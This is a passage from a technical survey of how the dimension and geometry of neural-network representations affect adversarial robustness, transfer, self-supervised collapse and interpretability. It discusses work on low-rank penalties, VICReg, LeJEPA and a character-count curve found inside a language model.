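Projection also cannot remove an adversarial example that already lies on the manifold. Stutz and colleagues searched for such examples by changing the parameters used to generate an image instead of its pixels. For letters drawn by a program, a slightly different rotation or shear could make a classifier mistake one letter for another. For real images, they replaced the program with a generative network, and the resulting changes included removing the tail of a handwritten 8. These examples were significantly harder to find than ordinary adversarial examples, but they existed on every dataset tested.

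Stutz and colleagues argue that on-manifold adversarial examples are generalisation errors, because natural data could contain them. When they increased the training set from 250 images to as many as 40,000, test error fell and on-manifold attacks succeeded less often, but the success rate of ordinary attacks barely changed. A regulariser that improves accuracy on new examples may therefore reduce on-manifold errors without protecting against ordinary attacks.

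### Low-rank representations under attack

Sanyal, Kanade and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via Deep Low-Rank Representations*, penalised the linear dimension of a hidden layer directly. They trained an additional matrix W, whose rank they capped at r, to reproduce the layer's activation vectors a:

R = average of |Wᵀ(a + b) − (a + b)|² + average of |1 − |a||

where b is a shift that the network also learns. The first term is small when the activations lie close to an r-dimensional flat subspace. The second keeps the length of each vector near 1, because the network could otherwise lower the first term by shrinking everything toward zero. The matrix W only affects training, and the finished network does not use it.

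Sanyal and colleagues trained networks on unaltered images, then attacked them with PGD. In a direct (white-box) attack, PGD uses the gradients of the network under attack. In a transferred (black-box) attack, it uses the gradients of an ordinary network, and the researchers test the resulting images on the low-rank network. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 20 PGD steps, with the penalty applied just before the final layer.

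| Network and budget | Ordinary, direct attack | Low-rank, direct attack | Low-rank, transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 8/255 | 31.0% | 78.5% | 56.8% |
| ResNet-50, 16/255 | 7.8% | 77.0% | 28.0% |
| ResNet-50, 20/255 | 4.5% | 76.6% | 20.6% |
| ResNet-18, 8/255 | 26.7% | 31.3% | 60.8% |
| ResNet-18, 20/255 | 2.3% | 15.7% | 23.6% |

The low-rank ResNet-50 has an accuracy of 95.4% on unaltered images, the same as the ordinary network. The direct attack on it did far less damage than the transferred one, so the direct attack clearly missed changes that work, and its results overstate the network's robustness. An attacker who knows the network can also use the transferred images, so the network's accuracy against such an attacker is at most 56.8% at 8/255 and 20.6% at 20/255.

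The likely cause is gradient masking, in which a network's gradients stop being useful to the attacker although adversarial examples still exist. Sanyal and colleagues ran the transferred attacks because they recognised that low-rank structure might cause masking. Extreme confidence can also cause it. If the correct class's score exceeds every other by 110, softmax gives the other classes probabilities too small for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is then exactly zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein (2020) demonstrated this effect on another CIFAR-10 defence in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. Dividing that network's scores by a constant restored the gradients and greatly reduced the measured robustness, although such rescaling doesn't change the network's decision on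 any input.

The ResNet-18 results don't have this inconsistency at these budgets, but they are much less impressive. The penalty raised accuracy at 8/255 from 26.7% to 31.3%, or to 37.6% when Sanyal and colleagues also applied it to an earlier layer. Even these figures probably overstate robustness, because the attack was weak. Going from 7 steps to 20 reduced the ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy at 16/255 from 31.2% to 7.8%, so 20 steps may not have been enough either. Sanyal and colleagues also found that extra steps could make a misclassified image correctly classified again, so an attack with a fixed number of steps was weaker than one that stopped at its first success.

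It is also unclear whether low rank caused the improvement. The ordinary network's last hidden layer already had an effective rank of about 10, so the penalty had little left to compress there. When Sanyal and colleagues instead built a low-rank layer into the network, at the same position and with the same limit on rank, the network was sometimes less robust than one without a low-rank layer. They suggest that the built-in layer blocks useful gradients early in training. If so, how training reaches a low rank matters as well as the rank itself.

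The evidence is clearer for random noise. When Gaussian noise affected 40% of the pixels on average, the penalty raised ResNet-18's accuracy from 57.7% to 75.1%. When the noise affected every pixel, accuracy rose only from 7.2% to 11.0%. Some benefit is plausible, because random noise spreads over many directions and a network can discard most of them.

### Smoothing the network around each image

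Jin and Rinard (2020), in *Manifold Regularization for Locally Stable Deep Neural Networks*, started from the graph-Laplacian penalty, which discourages different outputs for neighbouring inputs. They noted that this penalty does not work in the usual way on CIFAR-10, because the 50,000 training images are too far apart to reveal much about the manifold near any one of them. They therefore created neighbours artificially.

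1. For each image x, choose a random perturbation p that changes every pixel value by either +ε or −ε.
2. Run x + p and x − p through the network.
3. Penalise the squared difference between the two outputs.
4. Also penalise differences in which hidden units are active, so that the network processes both images in nearly the same way.

This method smooths the network in random directions of pixel space, not only along the data manifold. It has no term for dimension, so its results are weak evidence about whether compression helps. They show how much robustness a geometric penalty can provide without adversarial training.

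With a ResNet-18 and a budget of 8/255, accuracy was 40.54% against a 20-step PGD attack with ten random restarts. Both penalties were needed for this result. The output penalty alone gave 20.11%, and the penalty on hidden units alone gave 24.87%. However, the gain in robustness greatly reduced accuracy on unaltered images, to 69.95%.

Jin and Rinard also used AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein designed to avoid common mistakes in testing defences. It consists of four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, and one of these uses a loss that does not depend on the scale of the classifier's scores. The other two are different kinds of attack, including Square Attack, which gradient masking cannot stop because it uses no gradients. When Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to more than 50 published classifiers, 13 had an accuracy more than 10 percentage points below the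 reported value.

Jin and Rinard's network kept most of its claimed robustness under an extended version of AutoAttack, with accuracy falling from 40.54% to 36.90%. Sanyal and colleagues did not use AutoAttack, and their own results from transferred attacks contradict their most striking findings.

Jin and Rinard also trained a much smaller network for which they could prove robustness. For 21.04% of the test images, an exact check confirmed that no change within 8/255 would produce a wrong answer. But the network classified only 36.66% of unaltered images correctly, and methods that build guarantees into training had achieved proven robustness on about 32% of images.

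### Comparison with adversarial training

Adversarial training attacks the network throughout training and teaches it to classify the altered images correctly. In Jin and Rinard's comparison, standard adversarial training was more accurate than their method both against PGD at 8/255 (45.8%) and on unaltered images (87.3%). The best variant they list reached 65.04% against PGD. Sanyal and colleagues did not compare their penalty with adversarial training.

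The main advantage of Jin and Rinard's method is that it trains faster, taking 3 hours on one graphics processor compared with 80 hours for standard adversarial training. It also protected against changes that it had not specifically trained for. When attacks were limited by the total squared change to the image instead of the change to each pixel, its accuracy was 57.53%, while the standard adversarially trained network scored below 5%. But a network trained against several kinds of attack reached 66.0% and was also more accurate on unaltered images.

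Adversarial training takes extra time, and Stutz and colleagues suggest that it also often lowers ordinary accuracy because the network must learn to handle off-manifold patterns as well as the task itself. On their artificial letters, training with roughly 1.5 to 2 times as much data recovered the lost accuracy.

### Keeping many directions with unequal variance

A network can become less sensitive to some directions without discarding them. In recordings of the mouse visual cortex, the n-th largest covariance eigenvalue is roughly proportional to 1/n. Nassar et al. (2020), in *On 1/n neural representation and robustness*, took this pattern from the recordings and imposed it on artificial networks. They report that it made the networks more robust to adversarial attacks.

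A 1/n spectrum is far from isotropic, but it falls too slowly to be low-rank. In a layer with 1,000 entries, the top 470 or so directions account for 90% of the variance, and the participation ratio is 34. If each eigenvalue were instead half the one before it, the top four directions would account for more than 90%, and the participation ratio would be 3.

The winding curve with 100 linear dimensions suggests why unequal variance could help. If each pair of coordinates has variance inversely proportional to its frequency, rather than equal variance, the curve's average squared rate of change falls from about 860 to about 280 times the flat circle's. The curve still occupies all 100 dimensions, but a small change in the angle produces a smaller movement along it, on average. This fits Jin and Rinard's results, in which smoothing improved robustness without any penalty on dimension.

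### Robustness benchmarks

Weak attacks had made many defences look better than they were, so researchers set up public leaderboards with standard tests. The best known is RobustBench. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), it covered more than 120 defended models and listed each one's accuracy under AutoAttack and its best known robust accuracy, which can be lower because a different attack sometimes does more damage.

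Each of RobustBench's main rankings uses one kind of budget, but a real attacker can choose among many kinds of change. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 defended models against nine types of attack, including colour shifts and small spatial distortions, at 20 strengths each. The models did reasonably well on average, but every one did worse than random guessing against the worst of the 180 attacks.

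## What do networks lose when their representations are compressed too far?

Compression can help a network ignore wrong labels and random noise, but it can also remove information needed for later tasks. If a layer maps two inputs to the same vector, no later layer can distinguish them. This does no harm as long as both inputs require the same output in every task. But people often reuse a trained network for tasks that its training did not cover, and those tasks may depend on differences that were irrelevant to the original one.

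### A circle does not fit on a line

Some information is lost for purely geometric reasons. Suppose that a layer has a single unit, and that f(t) is its activation for a photograph of the cup at angle t. Standard layers are continuous functions, so f has no jumps. Now compare photographs taken from opposite sides:

g(t) = f(t) − f(t + 180°)

Turning the cup by 180° flips the sign of g, because g(t + 180°) = f(t + 180°) − f(t) = −g(t). A continuous function that takes both signs must be zero somewhere, so some pair of photographs from exactly opposite sides has the same activation. If the handle points left in one and right in the other, the rest of the network cannot distinguish the two directions.

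By the Borsuk–Ulam theorem, any continuous map from a D-dimensional sphere to D coordinates sends some pair of opposite points to the same place. A layer can therefore be too narrow to keep all inputs distinct even when it has as many units as the data have intrinsic dimensions. For example, a circle is one-dimensional but needs two coordinates, and the surface of a ball is two-dimensional but needs three.

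A finite training set can hide the problem. With 360 photographs taken one degree apart, the unit can output 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 359, which keeps every training photograph distinct. But between 359° and 360° the output has to fall from 359 back to 0, so it changes 359 times as fast there as anywhere else. For a new photograph at 359.5°, the unit might output about 180, the value for the opposite side of the cup. Jacot found this kind of steepness in networks with too few dimensions.

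Linear classifiers face a stricter limit. *RankMe* (Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues, 2022) uses the classical result that linearly predicting several targets from a representation with R linear dimensions leaves a squared error of at least the sum of the targets' squared singular values, excluding the R largest. With ten equally large classes, each class can have a target that is 1 for its members and 0 otherwise. Once centred, these targets have nine equal non-zero singular values, so a three-dimensional representation leaves at least two-thirds of their variance unexplained. The classifier can still pick the right class every time if the classes are suitably arranged, for example at ten points around a circle.

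Cover's theorem, which Garrido and colleagues also use, gives a linear classifier's capacity for labels unrelated to the representation. Unless the points are specially arranged, flat boundaries through the origin in R dimensions can produce half of all the ways to divide 2R points into two groups. Reducing a representation from 512 dimensions to nine therefore lowers the capacity from 1,024 points to 18.

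### Tighter classes transfer worse

In *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020) measured how well features transfer to other datasets when the loss makes each class's representations cluster more tightly. They trained eight ResNet-50 classifiers on ImageNet with each of nine losses. These included ordinary softmax cross-entropy; label smoothing, which gives every wrong class a small share of the target; and cosine softmax, which scores a class only by the angle between its weights and the feature vector. They then froze the networks and trained linear classifiers on the last hidden layer for eight other image datasets.

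They also measured class separation on the ImageNet training images, defined as

1 − (average cosine distance within classes) / (average cosine distance overall)

The measure is 0 if the members of a class are as far apart as images in general, and 1 if each class has collapsed to a single direction. The table shows this measure and some of the accuracies.

| Loss | Class separation | ImageNet | Food | Cars | Pets |
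|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.349 | 77.0% | 74.6% | 60.3% | 92.0% |
| Label smoothing | 0.420 | 77.6% | 72.7% | 54.8% | 92.9% |
| Penalty on large scores | 0.601 | 77.7% | 68.1% | 48.3% | 92.3% |
| Cosine softmax | 0.641 | 77.9% | 62.0% | 36.7% | 91.1% |
| Squared error | 0.845 | 77.2% | 39.8% | 15.3% | 84.7% |

Every alternative loss except squared error gave significantly higher ImageNet accuracy than softmax, but softmax features transferred best to most of the other datasets. Across the nine losses, greater class separation went with lower average transfer accuracy (rank correlation −0.93).

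The loss functions differ in more than how tightly they pack the classes, so a second experiment, which varies the temperature of cosine softmax, is more informative. Raising the temperature from 0.04 to 0.08 increased class separation from 0.562 to 0.770. ImageNet accuracy was 77.6% at both temperatures, but accuracy fell from 45.1% to 25.7% on Cars and from 82.2% to 63.2% on a dataset of flowers. Tuning the temperature on ImageNet alone would not have revealed these drops. At a temperature of 0.01, ImageNet accuracy was only 74.9%, but the features were the best of the series on nearly every transfer dataset.

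A network can lose the variation within each class while keeping many linear dimensions overall. If each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes collapsed to a single point, and these points were evenly spread, the last hidden layer's representations would still span 999 linear dimensions. But ImageNet has only one class for sports cars, so a network that gives them all the same vector has discarded what distinguishes one car model from another. The effective rank of the representations across the whole dataset can therefore be high even when they are useless for finer distinctions.

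### The last layers do most of the damage

The nine losses produced similar representations through the first two-thirds of the network and clearly different ones only in the last third. This explains why the transfer penalty nearly vanished when Kornblith and colleagues trained the whole network further on each new dataset instead of freezing it. The earlier layers still held the necessary information, and further training changes the last layers substantially. After this training, average accuracy was 86.2% for softmax and 85.1% for cosine softmax, and both reached 91.3% on Cars. A larger gap remained on SUN397, a dataset of scenes, where softmax reached 63.4% and cosine softmax 56.9%.

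Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023), in *The Tunnel Effect*, located the change more precisely by training a linear classifier on every layer of a network. In a VGG-19 trained on CIFAR-10, the classifier on the seventh layer already reached 98% of the network's final accuracy. The later layers, which they call the tunnel, added almost no accuracy but reduced the rank of the representations to about ten, the number of classes. (They counted the singular values of the covariance matrix that exceeded a thousandth of the largest.)

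They then used the same layers to classify images from ten CIFAR-100 classes that the network had never seen. In most of their experiments, accuracy was highest at the last layer before the tunnel and fell through the tunnel along with the rank. Layers differ in more ways than rank, so this pattern alone does not show that the falling rank caused the drop in accuracy.

Masarczyk and colleagues also trained a VGG-19 on five of the CIFAR-10 classes and then on the other five. Accuracy on the first five fell from 92.04% to 50.84%, a common problem called catastrophic forgetting. Restoring the tunnel's weights from the first task made almost no difference. Retraining a linear classifier on the restored tunnel's output raised accuracy only to 56.1%, but attaching one directly to the layer before the tunnel raised it to 74.4%. Much of the information the network seemed to have forgotten was still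 present in that layer and was lost when the tunnel compressed it.

The number of classes affects where compression begins. If the tunnel is taken to start where accuracy reaches 95% of its final value, it began at layer 20 of a 34-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 and layer 29 on CIFAR-100. On CINIC-10, which has ten classes but several times as many images as CIFAR-10, it began at layer 17, so extra images did not postpone it. In fully connected networks, adding layers only lengthened the tunnel. Masarczyk and colleagues also found that shorter VGG networks were about as accurate as the full network and forgot much less, as long as they had at least as many layers as the full network had before its tunnel.

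Later layers cannot recover information lost in earlier ones, so taking features from a layer before the tunnel helps only if the earlier layers have kept enough information. Brown and colleagues found that excessive weight decay or dropout also lowers the peak dimension near the start of the network.

### Self-supervised learning needs a force against collapse

A supervised classifier has to keep its classes apart, but self-supervised learning has no labels to ensure this. If a network only has to give the same vector to two altered copies of an image, called views, it can succeed by giving every image the same vector. It can also collapse partially, producing vectors that differ along only a few directions. Training therefore needs something that pushes the representations apart.

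Bardes, Ponce and LeCun (2021), in *VICReg*, do this with two explicit penalties. For two batches of vectors Z and Z′, one from each view, the loss is

25 · s(Z, Z′) + 25 · [v(Z) + v(Z′)] + c(Z) + c(Z′)

The invariance term s is the average squared distance between the two vectors of an image. The variance term v asks each of the d coordinates to have a standard deviation σⱼ of at least 1 across the batch:

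v(Z) = (1/d) Σⱼ max(0, 1 − σⱼ)

The covariance term c penalises coordinates that vary together:

c(Z) = (1/d) Σᵢ≠ⱼ Cᵢⱼ²

where Cᵢⱼ is the covariance of coordinates i and j. Two coordinates are enough to show what each term prevents.

- If both coordinates are constant, v = 1 and c = 0.
- If both have a standard deviation of 1 but are always equal, v = 0 and c = 1.
- If both have a standard deviation of 1 and are uncorrelated, v and c are both 0.

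So the variance term alone prevents the vectors from all collapsing to a single point, but they can still all lie on one line. The covariance term penalises the same covariances as the decorrelation loss that Liu and colleagues tried on language models, so it also favours a high linear dimension.

If v contained the variance instead of the standard deviation, its gradient would shrink to zero as a coordinate's values approached their mean, and training could do almost nothing to reverse a collapse.

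Bardes and colleagues tested the two penalties by training a ResNet-50 on ImageNet without labels for 100 passes through the data, then fitting a linear classifier to its frozen features. With neither penalty, the representations collapsed. The variance penalty alone gave 57.5% accuracy, and adding the covariance penalty raised this to 68.6%. The network therefore lost accuracy by using too few directions, even when it avoided total collapse. The penalties added little to methods that already had other safeguards against collapse. For example, BYOL, which trains one network to match a slowly changing copy of itself, reached 69.3% without them and 69.5% with both.

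Self-supervised learning still involves some compression. The invariance term removes differences between the views, such as crop position and colour balance, and in that sense lowers the dimension. The penalties preserve only the variation that remains. Bardes and colleagues also apply all three terms to the output of an extra three-layer network, the expander, which they discard after training. The layer used afterwards comes before the expander, so it does not have to meet the constraints exactly.

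### Effective rank as a warning sign

Self-supervised networks can partially collapse, so the effective rank of a network's vectors might be used to judge it without labels. Garrido and colleagues computed this rank from the singular values of the vectors for about 25,600 training images. They compared it with the accuracy of linear classifiers for 110 networks, trained with five methods and evaluated on up to 11 datasets.

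Among networks trained with the same method, those with a higher effective rank generally did better, both on ImageNet and on other datasets. Choosing the training settings by highest rank, which requires no labels, gave ImageNet accuracy less than half a percentage point lower on average than choosing them with labelled validation images. The gap was larger in some cases. For SimCLR trained on photographs of plants and animals, the temperature setting with the highest rank gave 27.1% accuracy, while the best setting gave 28.6%.

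High rank was necessary for good performance but did not guarantee it. Among the VICReg networks, the one with the highest rank was not the best on Cars. A network that gave every image a random vector would have nearly the highest possible rank but would be useless. Garrido and colleagues therefore warn against comparing ranks between methods. Their experiments also varied settings that affect more than rank, such as the weights of the loss terms, so even when rank predicts performance well, it may not be the cause.

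This seems to contradict Ansuini and colleagues, who found lower test error in ImageNet classifiers with a lower-dimensional last layer. But they measured intrinsic rather than linear dimension, and their networks only had to perform the task they were trained on. A self-supervised network has no fixed set of classes, so a later task may need a direction that the network has dropped.

### Is an isotropic Gaussian the right target?

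Balestriero and LeCun (2025) argue in *LeJEPA* that if nothing is known about the later task, representations should follow an isotropic Gaussian distribution, with equal variance in every direction. They compare distributions with the same total variance and assume that the user freezes the network and fits a simple predictor to its output.

A linear predictor with a penalty of strength λ on its squared coefficients keeps a fraction a/(a + λ) of the signal along a direction, where a is the total squared length of the representations along that direction. If a is 4 along one direction and 1 along another, and λ = 1, the predictor keeps 80% of a signal in the first and 50% in the second. Equalising the two at 2.5 keeps 71% in either, which helps tasks that depend only on the weaker direction and hurts those that depend only on the stronger one. Balestriero and LeCun prove that for any unequal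 distribution, there is some task on which the equal one has less error from lost signal, but this worst-case guarantee doesn't establish that equalising helps on a typical task.

They also prove that equal variances minimise the total variance of the coefficients when there is no penalty (λ = 0). With noise of variance 1, that total is 1/4 + 1 = 1.25 for the unequal directions and 0.8 for the equal ones. Lower variance in the coefficients need not mean better predictions, which weakens the argument. Without a penalty, doubling a coordinate halves its coefficient and leaves every prediction unchanged.

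Neither result requires a Gaussian shape. The argument for that shape comes from a separate theorem about predictors that average the labels of nearby examples. Under additional regularity conditions, the isotropic Gaussian minimises the bias component of their error.

LeJEPA pushes representations toward an isotropic Gaussian by adding a penalty called SIGReg to the usual loss for agreement between views. SIGReg projects each batch of representations onto many random directions and measures how far each projection is from a standard normal distribution. If the projection onto every direction were exactly standard normal, the representations would follow an isotropic Gaussian. Balestriero and LeCun report 79% accuracy on ImageNet for a linear classifier on a large vision transformer trained this way.

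But *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* (Das and Chaudhari, 2026) shows that LeJEPA's penalty, SIGReg, often fails to detect collapse. Das and Chaudhari confined batches of 256 vectors to 32 of 64 dimensions and adjusted them to minimise SIGReg. Its underlying statistical test still accepted 90% of these batches as isotropic. Larger batches made the test stricter, but more random directions did not. In real training runs, the participation ratio of LeJEPA's features stayed far below the number of coordinates, so LeJEPA's accuracy is not evidence that perfectly isotropic features are best.

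Das and Chaudhari also argue that the Gaussian target conflicts with agreement between views. In an isotropic Gaussian, the length of a vector is independent of its direction. But the penalty for disagreement between an image's views grows with the square of the vector's length, so training can lower it by giving ambiguous images shorter vectors. Suppose two images have disagreements of 0.1 and 0.4, and one has a vector of length 1 and the other a vector of length 2. The total penalty is 4 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.4 = 0.8 if the more ambiguous image has the shorter vector and 1.7 if it has the longer one.

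To test this, they replaced SIGReg with separate penalties on the lengths, on the directions and on any dependence between the two. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, SIGReg gave 78.92% accuracy over three seeds. All three penalties together, which enforce the Gaussian more strictly, gave 79.98%, and dropping the independence penalty raised accuracy to 81.00%. Even without that penalty, the method spreads directions evenly over the whole sphere, so both sides want representations that use many dimensions and disagree about the exact shape of the target distribution.

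### Falling rank in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a network learns from rewards which actions to take. Q-learning, a widely used method, trains it to estimate the total future reward of each action. The target for each estimate is

reward received + γ · (highest estimate for the next situation)

where γ is slightly below 1. Part of the target is thus the network's own output, and it shifts as training proceeds.

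*Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that the effective rank of a network's learned features falls during Q-learning. This happened when networks learned Atari games from a fixed set of recorded play, even when the set was four times as large. It also happened when networks gathered their own experience, and sooner when they took more training steps. Falling rank was strongly associated with poor play, though low rank may not be the only problem in Q-learning.

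Low rank could plausibly cause worse play. As a player improves, it reaches new situations and its targets change, so Q-learning resembles a long series of transfers to new tasks. Features that merged two situations early on may have to separate them later. But extra training steps could also explain the association, because they give a network more opportunity to fit errors in its own estimates, which could both harm its play and lower the rank. Separating these explanations would require keeping the rank high while leaving the data, the targets and the number of steps unchanged.

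### Some tasks reward compression

Tightly clustered classes help when a new task uses the classes the network was trained on. Kornblith and colleagues trained new linear classifiers for the original 1,000 ImageNet classes on features of 40,000 held-out images, and the losses with greater class separation now did better than softmax. Class overlap also explains why label smoothing improved accuracy on Pets but not on Cars, since 25 of the 37 cat and dog breeds in Pets are ImageNet classes. Kornblith and colleagues describe tightly clustered features as overfitted to the training classes rather than to the training images.

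Compression also helps networks recognise unfamiliar inputs. If each known class occupies a small cluster, an image of something else is more likely to fall outside all of them. In *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025) compared the layers of a VGG-17 and found that more collapsed layers were better at detecting unfamiliar images but worse for transfer. They concluded that the two tasks should use different layers.

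Their network has an encoder, a projector and a final layer that classifies the image. The encoder produces features for transfer, and a penalty discourages these features from collapsing by pushing each vector away from its nearest neighbour in the batch. The projector's two layers encourage collapse. Their weights are fixed throughout training in the evenly spread arrangement that class means approach in neural collapse.

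Harun and colleagues trained this network on 100 ImageNet classes and tested it on eight other datasets. Transfer error is the error of a small classifier trained on the network's frozen features. Detection error is the share of unfamiliar images that the network accepts as familiar when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar images.

| VGG-17 | Transfer error | Detection error |
|---|---|---|
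| Ordinary network | 49.54% | 94.92% |
| New network, encoder | 41.85% | 87.62% |
| New network, projector | 66.36% | 65.10% |

Within the new network, the encoder was much better for transfer than the projector, which was much better at detecting unfamiliar images. Error on the original 100 classes rose only slightly, from 12.18% to 12.62%. Detection also improved over ordinary networks in the two other architectures tested, by 28 points in a ResNet-18 and 7 points in a small vision transformer. However, the VGG-17 projector still accepted about two-thirds of the unfamiliar images.

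The transfer gains are less certain. They were 1.7 points in the ResNet-18 and almost zero in the transformer. In the VGG-17, the gain seems to depend on Harun and colleagues also replacing batch normalisation in the encoder with a method that does not use statistics from the rest of the batch. When they kept batch normalisation and applied the rest of their design, transfer error was 51.96%, slightly worse than in the ordinary network. The replacement weakened collapse in the encoder, as their account predicts, but it may also have helped because statistics from the training images do not suit new datasets.

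## Are low-dimensional representations easier to interpret?

Some researchers want low-dimensional representations because they hope these will be easier to interpret, since people can plot two or three dimensions but not 4,096. However, "interpretable" can mean several things.

- A single coordinate tracks a single property, so that someone can read the property off one number.
- The representations form a shape that a person can plot and label.
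- Someone can change the representation and correctly predict how the network's behaviour will change.

A representation can be interpretable in one of these senses but not another. If the representations of the photographs of the cup on its turntable form a perfect circle, anyone can plot it and label it with angles. But neither coordinate alone gives the angle. For example, cos t is the same for t and −t. Adding a fixed vector to every point would also move most of them off the circle, with unknown effects on later layers.

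### A curve that stores a character count

The most detailed study of a readable curve in a language model is *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first appeared October 2025). It examines how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text. The model receives text as a list of integers, one per token, which do not indicate how many characters each token contains. So it has to count the characters in the current line, infer the line width from earlier lines and compare the remaining space with the length of the next word.

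In one prompt, the line width is 50 characters and the current line already has 42. The model should predict a line break if the next word is "aluminum", which does not fit, but continue the line if it is "tin".

Gurnee and colleagues wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and averaged the model's early-layer representations for each character count from 1 to 150. The averages lie along a twisting curve with an intrinsic dimension of 1, but six linear directions are needed to capture 95% of the variance.

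Bending the curve through six dimensions is a compromise between placing the 150 counts on a straight line and giving each its own perpendicular direction. A straight line would need either very long vectors or very small gaps between neighbours, and transformers rescale their vectors, which removes most differences in length. Perpendicular directions would separate all the counts but take up 150 dimensions.

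The winding curve built from cosines and sines shows how the compromise works. With k = 3 it has six dimensions. If its points have length 1, the similarity (inner product) of two points separated by an angle θ is

(cos θ + cos 2θ + cos 3θ) / 3

The similarity is 1 at 0° and 0.74 at 20°, whereas a flat circle gives 0.94 at 20°, so the extra dimensions make neighbours easier to tell apart. However, similarity no longer falls steadily with distance. It drops to −0.33 at 60° and rises to 0 at 120°. Haiku's count curve has the same pattern, which Gurnee and colleagues call ringing. They reproduced it in a simulation of 100 points on a six-dimensional sphere, where each point attracted its neighbours and repelled all the others.

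### How attention heads build and use the curve

An attention head is a component that copies information from earlier tokens to the current one. It computes a query vector from the current token and a key vector from each earlier token, and gives the most weight to the tokens whose keys have the largest inner product with the query.

Five heads in the model's first layer produce most of the initial count. For the first few tokens of a line, each head puts its weight on the preceding line break, then spreads it over recent tokens. Its output is roughly the number of tokens times an average length of about four characters, corrected for unusually long or short tokens. Each head covers a different range of positions, and their almost straight outputs add up to a curve. These five heads explain 93% of the variance in the count, and 11 heads from the first two layers explain 97%.

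At the token for the line break, the model stores the width of the previous line on a similar curve. "Boundary heads" compare the count with this width. Their weights rotate the count curve so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. If both curves were circles with 2° per character, a 10° rotation would align a count of 45 with a width of 50, and every other count with a width five characters larger. The head therefore gives most weight to the line break when the line is nearly full. A one-dimensional code could not do this, because the inner product would multiply the count by the width, giving a result that grows steadily with the count and has no peak near the boundary.

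One boundary head produces about the same output with 5 characters left as with 17. The model distinguishes all the distances that matter by combining several heads with different offsets.

Late in the network, the number of characters left on the line and the length of the next word vary along nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate cases where the word fits from cases where it does not. A boundary fitted to averages had an AUC of 0.91 on real text, meaning it had a 91% chance of ranking a randomly chosen line break above a randomly chosen other token, compared with 50% for guessing.

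Gurnee and colleagues tested this account by intervening in the model.

- Deleting the count's subspace from an early layer greatly worsened predictions of line breaks but had little effect on other tokens.
- In the "aluminum" prompt, they subtracted the average vector for the true count and added the average for another count. Changing only the six-dimensional part was enough to change whether the model broke the line.
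- They noticed that the counting heads also respond to "@@", a marker in listings of changes to computer code. Inserting it into ordinary prose drew the heads' attention away from the line break and disrupted the prediction. Most of the 180 other character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect.

The count is thus interpretable as a shape and as a target for intervention, though not as a single coordinate. It was still not easy to find, despite its low dimension. The researchers first looked for the relevant quantities directly and made little progress, because they did not yet know which quantities the model tracked or at which tokens. It helped that characters are easy to count, so the researchers could label every example exactly.

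Haiku learned the curve without any known penalty on dimension, and such a penalty might have made it worse. The comparison of 0.74 with 0.94 suggests that flattening six dimensions to two would make the representations of neighbouring counts more alike, and the model must distinguish those counts.

### Sparse autoencoders cut curves into pieces

Gurnee and colleagues found the curve using a method related to the sparse autoencoder, the standard tool for finding interpretable directions without labels. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each representation as a sum of a few of them, with non-negative weights. Researchers hope that each direction stands for one concept. This approach suits concepts that are either present or absent better than concepts that vary continuously.

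A sparse autoencoder can represent a curve using a small, fixed group of directions that spans the curve's subspace, with weights that vary along the curve. It can also use many directions, each active on only a short stretch of the curve. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) examined which of these happens. They trained five types of sparse autoencoder on one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, with dictionaries 8 or 16 times as large as the layer, and studied concepts such as years, colours, temperatures and days of the week.

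The autoencoders mostly fell between the two options. They needed many more directions to reconstruct a manifold than its subspace has dimensions, and many of these directions covered overlapping parts of the manifold. In the case of calendar years, some directions were active for years ending in a particular digit, while others indicated the decade. Looking at one such direction would not reveal that the years form a line. Bhalla and colleagues call this regime dilution. In tests on artificial data with known shapes, it appeared when the autoencoder could use too many directions at once.

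The count curve in Haiku is a more favourable case. Ten dictionary directions cover it, each active over a range of counts such as 35–55 or 45–65 characters, and two or three are active at a time. Dictionaries of three sizes divided the curve in nearly the same way, so larger ones did not divide it more finely. However, Gurnee and colleagues selected directions whose activity varied smoothly and strongly with the count, which could have excluded redundant ones. They also found several directions that covered the same counts but responded differently to the line width. They still describe dividing the curve into pieces as a "complexity tax", because a rotation of one curve becomes a long list of interactions between pieces.

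To put the pieces back together, Bhalla and colleagues look at which directions are active at the same time. They set sᵢ to 1 if direction i is active and −1 if not, and fit the Ising model from physics:

probability of s ∝ exp(Σᵢ hᵢsᵢ + Σᵢ<ⱼ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ)

The term hᵢ accounts for how often a direction is active overall, and Jᵢⱼ for the direct link between two directions. Both positive and strongly negative values of Jᵢⱼ are signs that two directions share a manifold. A positive value means they tend to be active together, as when both help to span a subspace, while a strongly negative value means they exclude each other, as tiles on different parts of a curve do.

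In a small test with three concepts and three directions for each, these links and a simpler measure of joint activity both grouped the directions correctly, but the angle between directions did not. Applied without labels, the method recovered manifolds for temperature, colour and political bias, and also found one for the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements. Bhalla and colleagues still regard it as a workaround, because directions that respond to several concepts make the groups less distinct.

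### Tools that look for whole manifolds

Other researchers have built tools that search for a manifold directly. Which tool to use depends on how much the user already knows about the concept.

Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, require the user to propose a shape. For dates on a circle, the ideal distance between two dates is

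2 sin(π · min(δ, 1 − δ))

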